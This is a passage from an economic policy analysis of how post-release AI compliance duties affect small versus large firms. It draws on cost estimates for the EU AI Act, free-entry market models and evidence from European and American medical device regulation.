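Every row covers the same firm under the same law, yet the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest. Pellegrino and colleagues consider the subscription method more realistic than the two above it. Under that method, about half of the cost (€146,400 in subscriptions) does not depend on sales. A firm a tenth of the size that paid the same subscriptions and assessment fee would spend 7.6 percent of its revenue on compliance, though vendors may well charge small customers less.

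Almost half of the subscription cost is the same €71,400, so the estimate doesn't independently confirm the 2021 figures. Pellegrino and colleagues treat that amount as a software fee, although it was mostly one employee's salary in the original. The estimate is also of little use for assessing duties after release, because it leaves out the risk management system, under which they had listed monitoring costs.

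For general-purpose models, the estimates are much lower relative to the size of the investment. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that compliance would add between 0.07 and 1.34 percent to the capital cost of building a model. It assumes that five full-time employees work on each model for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the model fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. These are mostly per-system costs, so the burden should be heaviest for the developer of the cheapest model that the law covers. The estimates are based on a European Parliament draft that differs from the law now in force, and most of the work they cover would presumably come before release.

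*Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (Frontier Economics, 2023), commissioned by the British government, uses a broader model to compare a central AI regulator, and changes to the rules for individual sectors, with a baseline of no new AI rules. Bans on certain systems reduce the value of the AI market much more than the other measures do, and greater consumer trust might offset some of the costs. None of the six main conclusions is about monitoring or firm size, but one is relevant to fixed costs. Frontier Economics warns that regulation could be expensive for companies outside the AI industry that build AI for their own use. A hospital or retailer in that position has no AI sales over which to spread F, so the savings from the tool have to cover it.

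Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, asked companies what compliance involves. They held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, with support from the German AI Association. The sample is small and the companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the answers help show which costs are new.

The online bank N26 said that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with the risk management rules that German banks already follow. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, saw human oversight as the only really new element. Such firms have already budgeted for much of the fixed cost F, provided that the authorities accept the same documents for both sets of rules, which N26 doubted. Because the overlap depends on the sector, a small medical software company may have less left to do than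 a larger maker of recruitment software.

Other answers support the critics. The chief executive of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, said that a start-up with a high-risk product must hire a regulatory officer "from day one", which is a clear example of a fixed cost. The software company SAP pointed out that one incident may have to be reported under several EU laws, which raises the variable cost for everyone.

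### The burden at different revenues

The upper end of the 2021 estimate gives a rough idea of how large a fixed cost can be. Spreading €330,000 over five years and adding €71,000 a year for maintenance comes to €137,000 a year.

| Yearly revenue | Burden | Maintenance alone |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| €10 million | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| €1 billion | 0.014% | 0.007% |

The maintenance column is more relevant to duties after release, but it includes only the cost of the management system and its documentation, not the cost of monitoring the product.

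Compliance costs remain a small share of the largest company's revenue even if it has many products. If it has forty high-risk systems and pays the upper estimate of €37,500 to document each one and have it reviewed, its yearly cost roughly triples to €430,000, or 0.04 percent of revenue. It would have to spend about €240,000 a year on each system for the cost to reach 1 percent.

These numbers also help to judge the critics' examples. The margins in the Harvard Kennedy School analysis implied that a start-up was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. A €137,000 bill would take that share from a company with revenue of about €1.4 million. In the R Street Institute's example, a start-up with $10 million in revenue faces a $2 million bill, more than ten times the European estimate.

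### Who gains from automated compliance

Much of the €137,000 pays for in-house work that AI may come to do cheaply, such as drafting procedures, updating documentation and preparing for audits. If AI did all of it at no cost, the outside audits and reviews would still cost up to €105,000 once and €9,000 a year, or about €30,000 a year with the one-time cost spread out. The burden on a company with €1 million in revenue would fall from 13.7 to 3 percent of revenue. The billion-euro company would still pay a share a thousand times smaller, but a small company could survive a gap of 3 percentage points much more easily than one of almost 14.

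The tools also cost money, however. Pellegrino and colleagues assumed subscriptions of up to €25,000 a year for data governance software and €50,000 for an AI governance platform. Together these would take 7.5 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the table. A flat subscription replaces one fixed cost with another. If vendors charge by use instead, part of the fixed cost F becomes variable cost v, and the small firm pays that part in proportion to its sales.

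Automation may also increase small firms' relative disadvantage if it mainly reduces the cost of reviewing flagged events. In the invented example at the start, a 90 percent cut in that cost would lower the multinational's burden from 2.2 to 0.4 percent, but the small firm's only from 12 to 10.2 percent. A 90 percent cut in fixed and per-system costs would instead reduce the disadvantage, leaving the small firm at 3 percent and the multinational at 2 percent. Small firms therefore gain most from tools that interpret the law, write the monitoring plan and run the tests, while large firms gain most from tools that sort millions of events.

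Some compliance work will be hard to hand over to AI. Deployers will still need competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and a provider remains responsible if its software misses a serious incident. Someone also has to check that the monitoring tool works, which a multinational can do once for forty products but a small firm has to do for just one. An AI system can write a monitoring plan in minutes, but as long as experts disagree about what good monitoring is, the firm can't be very sure that an authority will accept it.

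In its paper on automated compliance, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that some AI regulations could take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Lawmakers would then have to specify whose costs determine the start date, because a multinational with its own engineers could automate its monitoring well before a 20-person company could afford to buy the same service.

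## When higher costs lead to fewer firms

A compliance bill of 14 percent of revenue could put one small company out of business without closing all of them. As each firm leaves, the others gain customers and can raise prices a little, until those that remain can cover their costs again. How far concentration rises depends on how many firms leave before that happens.

### A market of identical firms

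Economists use free-entry models to study how costs affect the number of firms in a market. In these models, firms keep entering as long as they can make a profit. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) surveys many versions. In one of the simplest, identical firms each decide how much to sell, taking their rivals' sales as given.

Buyers pay P = a − bQ per unit, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the price cut needed to sell one more unit. Each unit costs a firm c to supply. F now stands for all of a firm's fixed costs, such as its developers' salaries, not just compliance costs. For a firm with one product, F also includes per-system costs.

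The number of firms, n, follows in four steps:

1. Selling one more unit earns a firm P − c but lowers the price by b on the q units it already sells. The firm stops expanding when the two are equal, at P − c = bq.
2. With n identical firms, total sales are nq. Substituting this into the price equation gives q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).
3. Each firm's profit before fixed costs is (P − c)q, or (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²). It shrinks as n grows.
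4. Firms enter as long as this profit covers F. Setting the two equal gives n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1, rounded down to a whole firm.

Because all the firms are the same size, the HHI is 10,000 divided by n. The table sets b at 1 and varies the rest.

| Situation | a − c | F | Firms | HHI | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duty | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1,111 | 9 |
| The duty raises fixed cost | 10 | 1.44 | 7 | 1,429 | 8.75 |
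| The duty raises fixed cost and buyers' trust | 12 | 1.44 | 9 | 1,111 | 10.8 |
| The duty raises unit cost by 1 instead | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1,250 | 8 |

At the start, each of the nine firms earns exactly enough to pay its fixed cost of 1. When the duty raises that cost to 1.44, all nine make a loss. If one leaves, the other eight earn 1.23 each, which is still too little. Once two have left, the other seven earn 1.56 each and can pay the higher cost.

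The number of firms changes proportionally less than the fixed cost does, because F is under a square root. A duty that adds 10 percent to every firm's fixed costs removes about 5 percent of the firms. Total sales fall by even less, and the market stays in the "moderately concentrated" band throughout.

A variable cost can also reduce the number of firms, as the last row shows, but the cost there is much larger. At the original sales, it comes to 1 per firm, compared with 0.44 for the fixed duty. A variable cost of 0.44 per unit would leave eight firms, while a fixed cost of 0.44 leaves seven. Critics of the duties are therefore right to worry more about fixed costs, but making the costs variable wouldn't remove the effect.

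The example starts with firms just breaking even, so any increase in F drives out at least one of them. But the market supports nine firms at any F between 0.83 and 1, so if F started at 0.83, it could rise by 20 percent before any firm left.

### When the duty makes buyers more willing to pay

In the third row, the duty makes the product worth more to buyers. An employer might pay more for a CV-screening tool if it knows the provider keeps checking the tool for bias. A 20 percent rise in a − c offsets the 44 percent rise in fixed cost, and the nine firms sell more than they did before the duty.

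Some of the best evidence for such an effect comes from medicine. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) studies coronary stents, small mesh tubes that treat narrowed heart arteries, in the United States and the EU from 2004 to 2013. American regulators required proof that a stent was both safe and effective, which often meant large clinical trials, while European certifiers looked only at safety. On average, doctors had 11 stents to choose from in the United States and 39 in the EU, as one would expect if testing makes entry expensive.

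Grennan and Town tested whether buyers valued the extra information by comparing European hospitals' use of stents that were going through American trials with their use of stents that weren't. Hospitals used the stents in trials more over time, and that usage became steadier. Neither trend appeared for the other stents. This is consistent with buyers learning from trial results and buying more as their uncertainty falls.

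But hospitals learned about stents from trials. Grennan and Town found practically no learning from everyday use in Europe, where nobody systematically linked stents to patients' outcomes. They estimate that surveillance after sale would raise welfare by 19 percent in the extreme case where it was as informative as trials and cost nothing extra. For AI, this suggests that a duty raises demand only if buyers can see the results, so incident reports that stay in an authority's files wouldn't persuade employers to pay more.

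Demand could also fall. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider of a language model and the firms that build on it. In the model, audits and fines increase safety spending but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. The trust effect could then bring back firms only if it outweighed that loss.

### Markets where firms differ

Real markets often contain a large firm with lower costs than the rest. Suppose one firm in the example can supply each unit for 2 less than its rivals. Before the duty, the market has that firm and six small ones, with an HHI of 1,852. When the duty raises every firm's fixed cost to 1.44, two small firms leave and the large firm's share grows from 33 to 38 percent. The HHI rises by 574 points to 2,426, compared with a rise of 318 when all the firms were identical. The large firm's profit also rises, from 8 to 9.7,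 even though it pays for the duty like every other firm, so it may have a motive to support the duty.

Niches allow more firms to survive, because weaker competition leaves each of them a higher margin. But they don't always make the number of firms less sensitive to costs. In one model in Polo's survey, each product competes only with its two nearest neighbours, and a 44 percent rise in fixed cost reduces nine firms to about eight. In another, every product competes with all the others and buyers' tastes are partly random, and the same rise leaves between six and seven firms, fewer than in the model with identical products. The results differ because margins rise by different amounts when a firm leaves. One departure may be enough for the rest to survive if margins rise sharply, but more firms have to leave if margins barely change.

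A firm with several products can respond to a per-system duty by withdrawing its least profitable product. Buyers then have fewer products to choose from, but the number of firms stays the same.

Growth in demand can offset a higher fixed cost. Polo explains that with constant unit costs, the number of firms depends on fixed cost relative to the size of the market. If the number of buyers grows by 44 percent, the market again supports nine firms at a fixed cost of 1.44. Corchón and Fradera found in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* that higher demand doesn't always have the expected effect in more general versions of the model. AI markets have been growing by much more than 44 percent. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) cites an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Goldstein and Salib's Minnesota Law Review essay, *AI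 Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), cites expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 for OpenAI alone. In a market that grows like this, the number of firms may rise after a duty takes effect and still be lower than it would have been without the duty.

The formula also assumes that a firm can escape its fixed costs by leaving. That is true of a yearly monitoring bill, but not of money already spent on development or approval, which economists call a sunk cost. Sunk costs discourage firms from entering, but firms that have paid them have less reason to leave. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, which covers 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates that risk makes sunk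 costs deter entry far more than their face value suggests.

This is another reason a duty after release should deter fewer newcomers than an approval process that costs the same. But the duty is more likely to push out a firm already in the market.

### Whether fewer firms is a loss

When there are fewer firms, the industry spends less on fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that free entry tends to attract too many firms when their products are the same. A new firm counts all its sales as a gain, including those it takes from rivals, which they call "business stealing". In the linear model above, seven firms enter a market where three would be best for society. In the nine-firm example, the best number is four.

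Mankiw and Whinston note that a government could improve such a market with an entry tax, such as a licence fee. A safety duty also adds a cost for each firm, but compliance uses up people's working time, whereas the government can spend tax revenue on something else. In the example, the combined benefit to buyers and firms is 40.5 before any change. A tax of 0.44 per firm raises this to 42.2, including the revenue, while a compliance cost of 0.44 per firm lowers it to 39.1. The duty is therefore worth having only if it prevents harm worth at least 1.4 in the same units. Buyers pay higher prices in both cases.

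When products differ, free entry can attract too few firms instead. Suppose a start-up sells a screening tool that handles nurses' CVs in Estonian. Hospitals that had no suitable tool before may gain more from it than they pay, but the start-up ignores that extra benefit when it decides whether to enter. If a duty drives it out, the total loss is larger than the start-up's lost profit. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) adds that too few firms enter whenever a newcomer increases its rivals' sales, as a start-up might if it persuaded cautious hospitals to try AI.

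The number of firms may also affect safety itself. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition can tempt developers of the most capable models to cut corners on safety research. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition among the firms that build on a model generally leads to more investment in safety, because those firms bear some of the costs when the model fails and so will pay more for a safer one. Both could be true, since the first claim is about competition between developers and the second is about competition between their customers. If so, a safety duty that drove out many of those customers could weaken the incentive to invest in safety, offsetting some of the duty's benefit.

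### Compliance next to the cost of training

For the developers of the largest models, compliance is a small part of F. Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt, into three kinds. Training is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, or training the model further for a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each area of application. Running the model adds a relatively low variable cost.

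The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra model cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the number of firms a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast", but they add that the market is also growing and that nobody knows whether costs or the market will grow faster. They say the AI Act's risk management and documentation requirements could burden smaller developers, but don't estimate how much. Even adding 1.34 percent to a model's capital cost, The Future Society's highest estimate, would reduce the number of frontier developers by less than 1 percent under the square-root rule.

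The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007) suggests another reason why compliance matters little at the frontier. It covers twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and distinguishes fixed costs that technology or the law imposes, such as the price of a plant or a licence, from those that firms choose in order to beat their rivals, such as advertising and research. As a market grows, imposed costs become less important and there is room for more firms. Costs that firms choose can grow with the market, because leading a larger market is more valuable.

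Polo illustrates this with a model of advertising in which γ measures how strongly customers respond to a firm's spending. If γ is above 1, a very large market supports at most about γ/(γ − 1) firms, however many customers it gains. At γ = 1.25 the limit is five firms, and at γ = 1.5 it is three. AI training fits this pattern, since developers spend more to have the best model. A legal duty mostly imposes a cost that firms don't choose, so its effect on concentration should fade as the market grows. That cost could become partly a choice if large firms started to advertise how thoroughly they monitor and buyers came to expect the same from every firm.

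Goldstein and Salib doubt that even training costs will keep competitors out. They weigh an upfront cost of about $1 billion and running costs of $5 billion against more than $10 billion in revenue, and conclude that the fixed cost does not exclude competitors. They also emphasize that other developers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published V3, a much better model, and gave its training cost as just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

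If they are right, compliance raises costs proportionally more for the followers than for the leaders. A duty that cost $1 million a year per model would add 1 percent to a $100 million training bill but 20 percent to a $5 million one. However, the duty may not apply to the followers. The EU and California both set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model, and a model that was cheap because it needed little computing may fall below them.

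### Where the duty could decide who survives

The cost of monitoring and incident reports is unlikely to determine whether frontier developers survive. If only two or three do, the price of computing and competition to build the best model will be a better explanation.

The entry formula doesn't apply to organizations that use AI in their own work, because they weigh a tool's savings against the cost of overseeing it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that few hospitals or law firms can afford to train a foundation model, so they have to rely on models that others have trained. If overseeing a hiring tool takes €6,000 of staff time a year and the tool saves €200 per vacancy, an employer needs to fill 30 vacancies a year to break even. A company that fills ten will go back to reading CVs, while one that fills 2,000 will save far more than it spends on oversight. Large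 organizations would then account for more of the AI in use, but the small company would stay in business unless its rivals gained a decisive advantage from their tools.

Compliance costs affect small providers of specialized systems the most, because these companies build on someone else's model and their other fixed costs can be low. Suppose nine CV-screening companies each have other fixed costs of €311,000 a year and just break even. Compliance at €137,000 a year, the upper estimate based on the figures of Renda and colleagues, would raise each company's fixed costs by 44 percent, and seven companies would remain. Without the one-off costs before release, compliance would cost €71,000 a year, and eight would remain. If the companies' other fixed costs were €3 million a year, the full €137,000 would reduce the number of firms by only about 2 percent.

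When development gets cheaper, compliance makes up a larger share of total costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a survey in which 60 percent of technology decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI. If other fixed costs in the example fell by half, the market would support 13 firms without the full duty and nine with it. The duty would then keep out four firms instead of two, but the market would have as many suppliers as it had before costs fell and the full duty was introduced.

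The duty is therefore most likely to determine whether a provider survives if it sells a single specialized product, has low development costs and competes with a large rival whose product customers see as much the same. Slow growth in demand would put such a provider at greater risk. CV-screening software comes fairly close to this description.

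## Medical devices: surveillance after sale and small manufacturers

Most manufacturers of medical devices are small, and they have had safety duties after sale for decades. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. About 90 percent are SMEs, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. This industry is therefore a good place to check whether duties after release drive small firms out. But device makers also have to get their products approved, which usually costs far more, and most of the evidence doesn't separate the two costs.

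### Duties after sale in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, sorts devices into four classes by risk, from class I (such as sticking plasters) up to class III (such as heart valves). Manufacturers of devices above class I need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organization that checks devices before they go on sale. A separate regulation, the IVDR, sets similar rules for laboratory tests and other in vitro diagnostics.

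*Post-market surveillance* is the collection and review of safety data on a product already on sale. Suppose a 20-person company sells software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, a product that would be in class IIa or higher. The company must follow a written plan for gathering complaints from hospitals, published studies and data on similar products. It must then judge whether the software's benefits still outweigh its risks, and present the results in a periodic safety update report. It must also actively collect data on how the software performs with real patients (clinical follow-up), or explain why that isn't necessary.

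The MDR's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are almost the same as the AI Act's, except that the MDR's two-day limit applies to serious threats to public health. Unlike the AI Act, the MDR also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. A company with few customers may need years of data to detect one.

American law requires less routine work. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but most of them don't have to write periodic safety reports. Instead, the FDA can require a study as a condition of approving a high-risk device, and section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it order surveillance of certain other devices, such as implants that stay in the body for more than a year.

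| Duty | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Written plan for every device | Complaint records, but no general duty to write a plan |
| Periodic safety report | Class I: when necessary; class IIa: at least every two years; classes IIb and III: at least every year | Mainly for devices in the highest class |
| Clinical follow-up | Standard, unless the manufacturer justifies leaving it out | If the FDA orders it or makes it a condition of approval |
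| Incident reports | 15, 10 or 2 days | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

The European duties mostly add to G, the yearly cost per product in the earlier formula, which a manufacturer pays even if nothing goes wrong. American costs depend more on incidents and on whether the FDA orders a study. They are probably lower on average, but riskier for a small company. The number of patients in a study depends on how rare the suspected problem is, not on the manufacturer's revenue, so a study that a multinational can easily afford could cost a small company more than the product earns.

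### What manufacturers say they spend

MedTech Europe, the trade association for European manufacturers, published detailed cost figures in *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024). The association wants simpler rules, so it has an interest in reporting high costs. In April 2024 it surveyed 138 makers of medical devices and 73 makers of diagnostics, slightly more than half of them SMEs.

In the first year, staff who worked on the quality management system and technical documentation accounted for 90 percent of the cost of getting and keeping certification, and notified body fees for 7 percent. Yearly maintenance, which presumably includes most surveillance work, accounted for 3 percent per device. Over five years, maintaining one device would make up about 13 percent of the total cost, excluding certificate renewal.

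A small percentage can still be a lot of money. Notified bodies charged device makers an average of €313,000 for certifying the quality management system and the technical documentation. If those fees were 7 percent of the total, the first year cost about €4.5 million and maintenance cost about €134,000 per device. These estimates are rough, because the fees and the percentages may come from different groups of companies and large manufacturers probably pull the averages up. But a company with €1 million in revenue would struggle to pay even a fraction of these amounts.

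Seventy percent of the manufacturers needed up to four months to update a surveillance report. MedTech Europe reasonably calls this time-consuming, but four months could mean full-time work throughout or a few days of work spread over that period.

Small firms fared worse than large ones on some measures but not all. SMEs reported steeper declines in important areas of innovation. Among makers of diagnostics, 37.5 percent of SMEs had no agreement with a notified body, compared with 9 percent of large companies. But the share of large device makers choosing the EU for their first launch fell by 33 percent, compared with 19 percent among SMEs. A large company that already sells in the United States can easily launch there first, while a small one may know only its home market. Similar shares of large device makers and SMEs, 86 and 91 percent, reported difficulty finding regulatory staff.

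Four German industry bodies (BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH) ran a second survey, *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025). They received usable answers from 245 manufacturers, of which 209 were based in Germany and 63 percent had fewer than 250 employees. They said they ran it "to gather further evidence in support of a revision proposal".

Fifty-three percent of the companies said they had cut research projects over the past five years because of the regulations, and nearly half of those reported cuts of more than 75 percent. Forty percent no longer launched innovations in the EU. Of the 22 companies that had made devices for rare diseases, 14 had discontinued some of them.

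These figures reflect how manufacturers explain their decisions. Over the same five years, three-quarters of the companies had trouble with their supply chains, and those planning to move production abroad also blamed energy prices and wages. A company facing these other pressures may find it hard to say how many projects it would have dropped without the MDR. The industry bodies recorded each company's size but published no results by size, so their survey doesn't show whether small firms suffered more.

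### The disputed figures on who cut products

The consultancy EY conducted the third survey for the European Commission, a less partisan sponsor. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported the results in *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026). EY collected 470 responses to an online questionnaire and held 41 interviews in 2023 and 2024. According to RAPS, 57 percent of respondents had reduced their range of devices. The figure was 69 percent among large companies and only 13 percent among SMEs.

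The three numbers fit together badly, which weakens what looks like strong evidence against the claim that regulation hurts small firms most. If they all describe the same respondents, the overall figure can reach 57 percent only if about 79 percent of those answering were large companies. That would be a very unusual sample in an industry where 90 percent of firms are SMEs. More likely, the percentages have different denominators. For example, 69 and 13 percent could be shares of the companies that made cuts, with the remaining 18 percent of unknown size. In that case, they would not show which companies were more likely to cut.

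Even if RAPS describes the percentages correctly, they don't show that the regulations affected large companies more severely. A company counts as having reduced its range whether it drops one device out of 60 or one out of seven. Suppose every device had the same 2 percent chance of being withdrawn. The chance that a company with n devices drops at least one would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 69 percent for a company with 58 devices and 13 percent for a company with seven. The whole gap could therefore arise even if the regulations affected every product equally.

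A company with only one device can't reduce its range without leaving the market, so the figures on companies that stopped production are more relevant to small firms. Those figures are inconsistent. RAPS writes that 17 percent stopped producing devices entirely, then quotes a passage from the study in which 24 percent "ceased production of devices for the EU market". The second figure is better supported because it comes from a direct quotation, but it could include companies that stopped making only some devices or that now sell only outside the EU. Neither figure is a rate of business failure, because a company that had closed is unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire.

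### The companies missing from the surveys

All three surveys covered existing companies, and MedTech Europe's mostly reached those that were managing to comply. Of the device makers in its survey, 93 percent had already brought at least part of their range under the new rules. The surveys would rarely include companies that had given up and couldn't include any that were never founded, so they may understate how many small firms the regulations kept out. They could also overstate the harm, because companies with complaints have more reason to answer.

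The surveys also do not separate the effects of surveillance from those of certification. The MDR makes these effects hard to separate because both sets of requirements become stricter as the risk class rises. If small manufacturers avoid class III, either could be the reason.

The transition to the MDR offers a better test. Devices certified under the old rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions. Their makers can wait for a new certificate, but Article 120 has required them to follow the MDR's surveillance and incident rules since May 2021. If surveillance alone drove out small manufacturers, some of these devices should have disappeared soon after that date, long before their certificates ran out. None of the three surveys reports withdrawals in a way that would show whether this happened.

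When the European Commission feared device shortages, it had the certification deadlines extended, while the surveillance duties stayed in force. This suggests that lawmakers thought certification was the greater threat to supply.

### What happened when approval became easier

Stronger evidence on entry comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), which studies the United States, where the FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a less strictly regulated class. Class III devices, the most strictly regulated of the three classes, generally need clinical evidence and premarket approval, at an average cost of $75 million. Most class II devices need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but showing this costs an average of $24 million and delays the launch by ten months. Most class I devices need little more than registration. The cost figures come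 from an older survey of 204 mostly young companies.

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied 12 moves from class III to II that the FDA made on its own initiative, including one for soft contact lenses, and a larger set of moves from class II to I. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in each affected device type with the change in similar types that stayed in their class. If yearly patents for a reclassified device rose from 8 to 24 while patents for comparable devices rose from 8 to 10, the estimated effect would be 16 minus 2, or 14 patents a year.

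This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. Rogers found no sign that they were diverging in the decade before reclassification. The FDA's decisions were also hard to predict, since the one on contact lenses took about ten years. As a further check, Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier numbers, devices for similar ailments, and devices the FDA reclassified later.

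| Outcome | From class III to II | From class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140–337%, with a similar rise in devices submitted to the FDA | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Entry by new firms | Up 600% in FDA submissions; up 164–284% in patent data | Up 72% in patent data |
| Entry by established firms | About fivefold increase | No clear change |
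| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious incidents | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

The 600 percent rise in new firms started from a very low base. Each device type attracted about one new firm every ten years before the change and about seven afterwards. That is still a large difference in a market with few suppliers.

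Small and inexperienced firms responded most. Rogers ranked companies by how much time they had spent in FDA reviews. Submissions from the least experienced quarter rose by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. Patenting also rose most among the firms with the fewest assets. Large companies could have produced a similar pattern by creating subsidiaries, so Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants that entered the market after a change in 2008. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

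The results support the part of the objection that links compliance costs to entry, since cheaper approval brought in many more small firms. But Rogers doesn't measure market shares, so the new firms may have taken customers from the market leaders or only shared a small part of the market. Established companies also moved into the device types that had left class III. Prices fell after devices moved from class II to class I, which points to stronger competition, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The estimate shrank to about 13 percent when Rogers matched devices to procedures using human coders instead of an AI model.

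The most important fact for the debate about duties after release is that the FDA kept the duty to report incidents. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries for devices in all three classes, so reclassification did not exempt the companies in the study. Some surveillance work probably disappeared, such as studies that the FDA had ordered as a condition of approval. But most of the savings came from approval, so the study shows little about what would happen if a government reduced surveillance.

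### Duties after sale in place of approval

Rogers argues that standards and liability can partly replace approval before sale. If so, a government could let more small firms enter the market without making products more dangerous. The argument depends on how American liability law treated different classes of device. In the 1990s, companies sued over a class II device could often cite the FDA's clearance in their defense. Once the device moved to class I, they lost that protection and had more reason to prevent injuries.

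Two further findings fit this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. Rogers also found no change in safety when the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after companies had lost the legal protection. If competition or better technology had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved again.

Liability deters small firms least, because a company with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million, even if its product causes $50 million in harm. Rogers found smaller safety gains at such companies and a sharp rise in the share of lawsuits that ended in bankruptcy. Easier approval brings many of these companies into the market. Rogers suggests requiring companies below a certain level of assets to carry insurance, so that insurers could set conditions such as incident reporting. Those conditions would in effect be duties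 after sale, and the companies would also have to pay premiums.

Incident reporting and monitoring could fill the same gap more directly, because they apply before anyone sues. The study doesn't test this, since no device type in it had an approval requirement replaced by a new monitoring duty. Its evidence for substitution therefore concerns liability much more than surveillance. Standards are a mixed case because a company has to design its product to meet them before the first sale. Surveillance can replace clinical trials only if it produces useful data, and Grennan and Town found that European hospitals learned almost nothing from their everyday use of stents.

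The strongest argument for replacing approval before launch with monitoring after sale is cost. Suppose that approval costs a start-up €1 million, that monitoring costs €200,000 a year for five years, and that three out of four new products fail in their first year. Monitoring would then cost an average of €400,000 per product, compared with €1 million for approval, because the start-up would pay for all five years only for the product that survives and for one year for each that fails.

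Whether that is safe may depend on how well people understand the product. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from class III to II increased the share of reports that involved serious incidents if the type was less than about 30 years old, and reduced it if the type was older. For moves from class II to I, the turning point was about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from fitting a straight line through varied cases. Still, most AI products are only a few years old. Experience from millions of uses can build up faster for software than for an implant, but regulators who wanted to replace approval with monitoring could not assume they already knew a new AI system's risks.

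### Small firms and new kinds of device

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern studied which companies bring the first device of a new kind to market. The first company to enter waited about 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval than later entrants. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, which makes sense if they have less money to cover their expenses while they wait.

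Approval times fell after the FDA published guidelines on its requirements, so much of the pioneer's delay seems to have come from uncertainty about them. The novelty of the technology had little effect on the delay. Later companies could follow the approval process that the pioneer had already worked out.

European manufacturers describe a similar problem. In MedTech Europe's survey, half of the device makers had seen at least one certificate seriously delayed or refused after a notified body challenged their clinical evidence, and they most often blamed unclear expectations. Both findings are about approval, but monitoring rules can be unclear too, as they still are for AI. Clear guidance would help a small company more than a multinational with its own legal department, and would not require weaker monitoring.

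### The European reform

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to change both the approval and the surveillance rules for devices. It expects the whole package to save more than €3 billion a year. Several of the changes would affect work after sale:

- Manufacturers would update their periodic safety reports less often.
- They would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration in health or threat to public health.
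- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead.
- An SME that uses an outside expert as its person responsible for regulatory compliance would need that person to be "available", no longer permanently and continuously.

Less frequent safety reports would reduce the yearly cost per device, which matters most to a company with one product and little revenue. The looser rule on outside experts would reduce a fixed cost, because several small companies could more easily share one expert. The longer deadline for reporting incidents would save less, since the manufacturer would still have to investigate and write the report.

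The proposal would also reduce the role of notified bodies in checking low- and medium-risk devices. It would therefore relax both approval and surveillance, whereas the case for substitution depends on keeping strong safeguards after sale when approval becomes easier. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member state governments broadly support the surveillance changes, but several worry about gaps and the combined effect of so many simplifications. Some also fear that lower fees for micro and small manufacturers would strain notified bodies, some of which are also SMEs.

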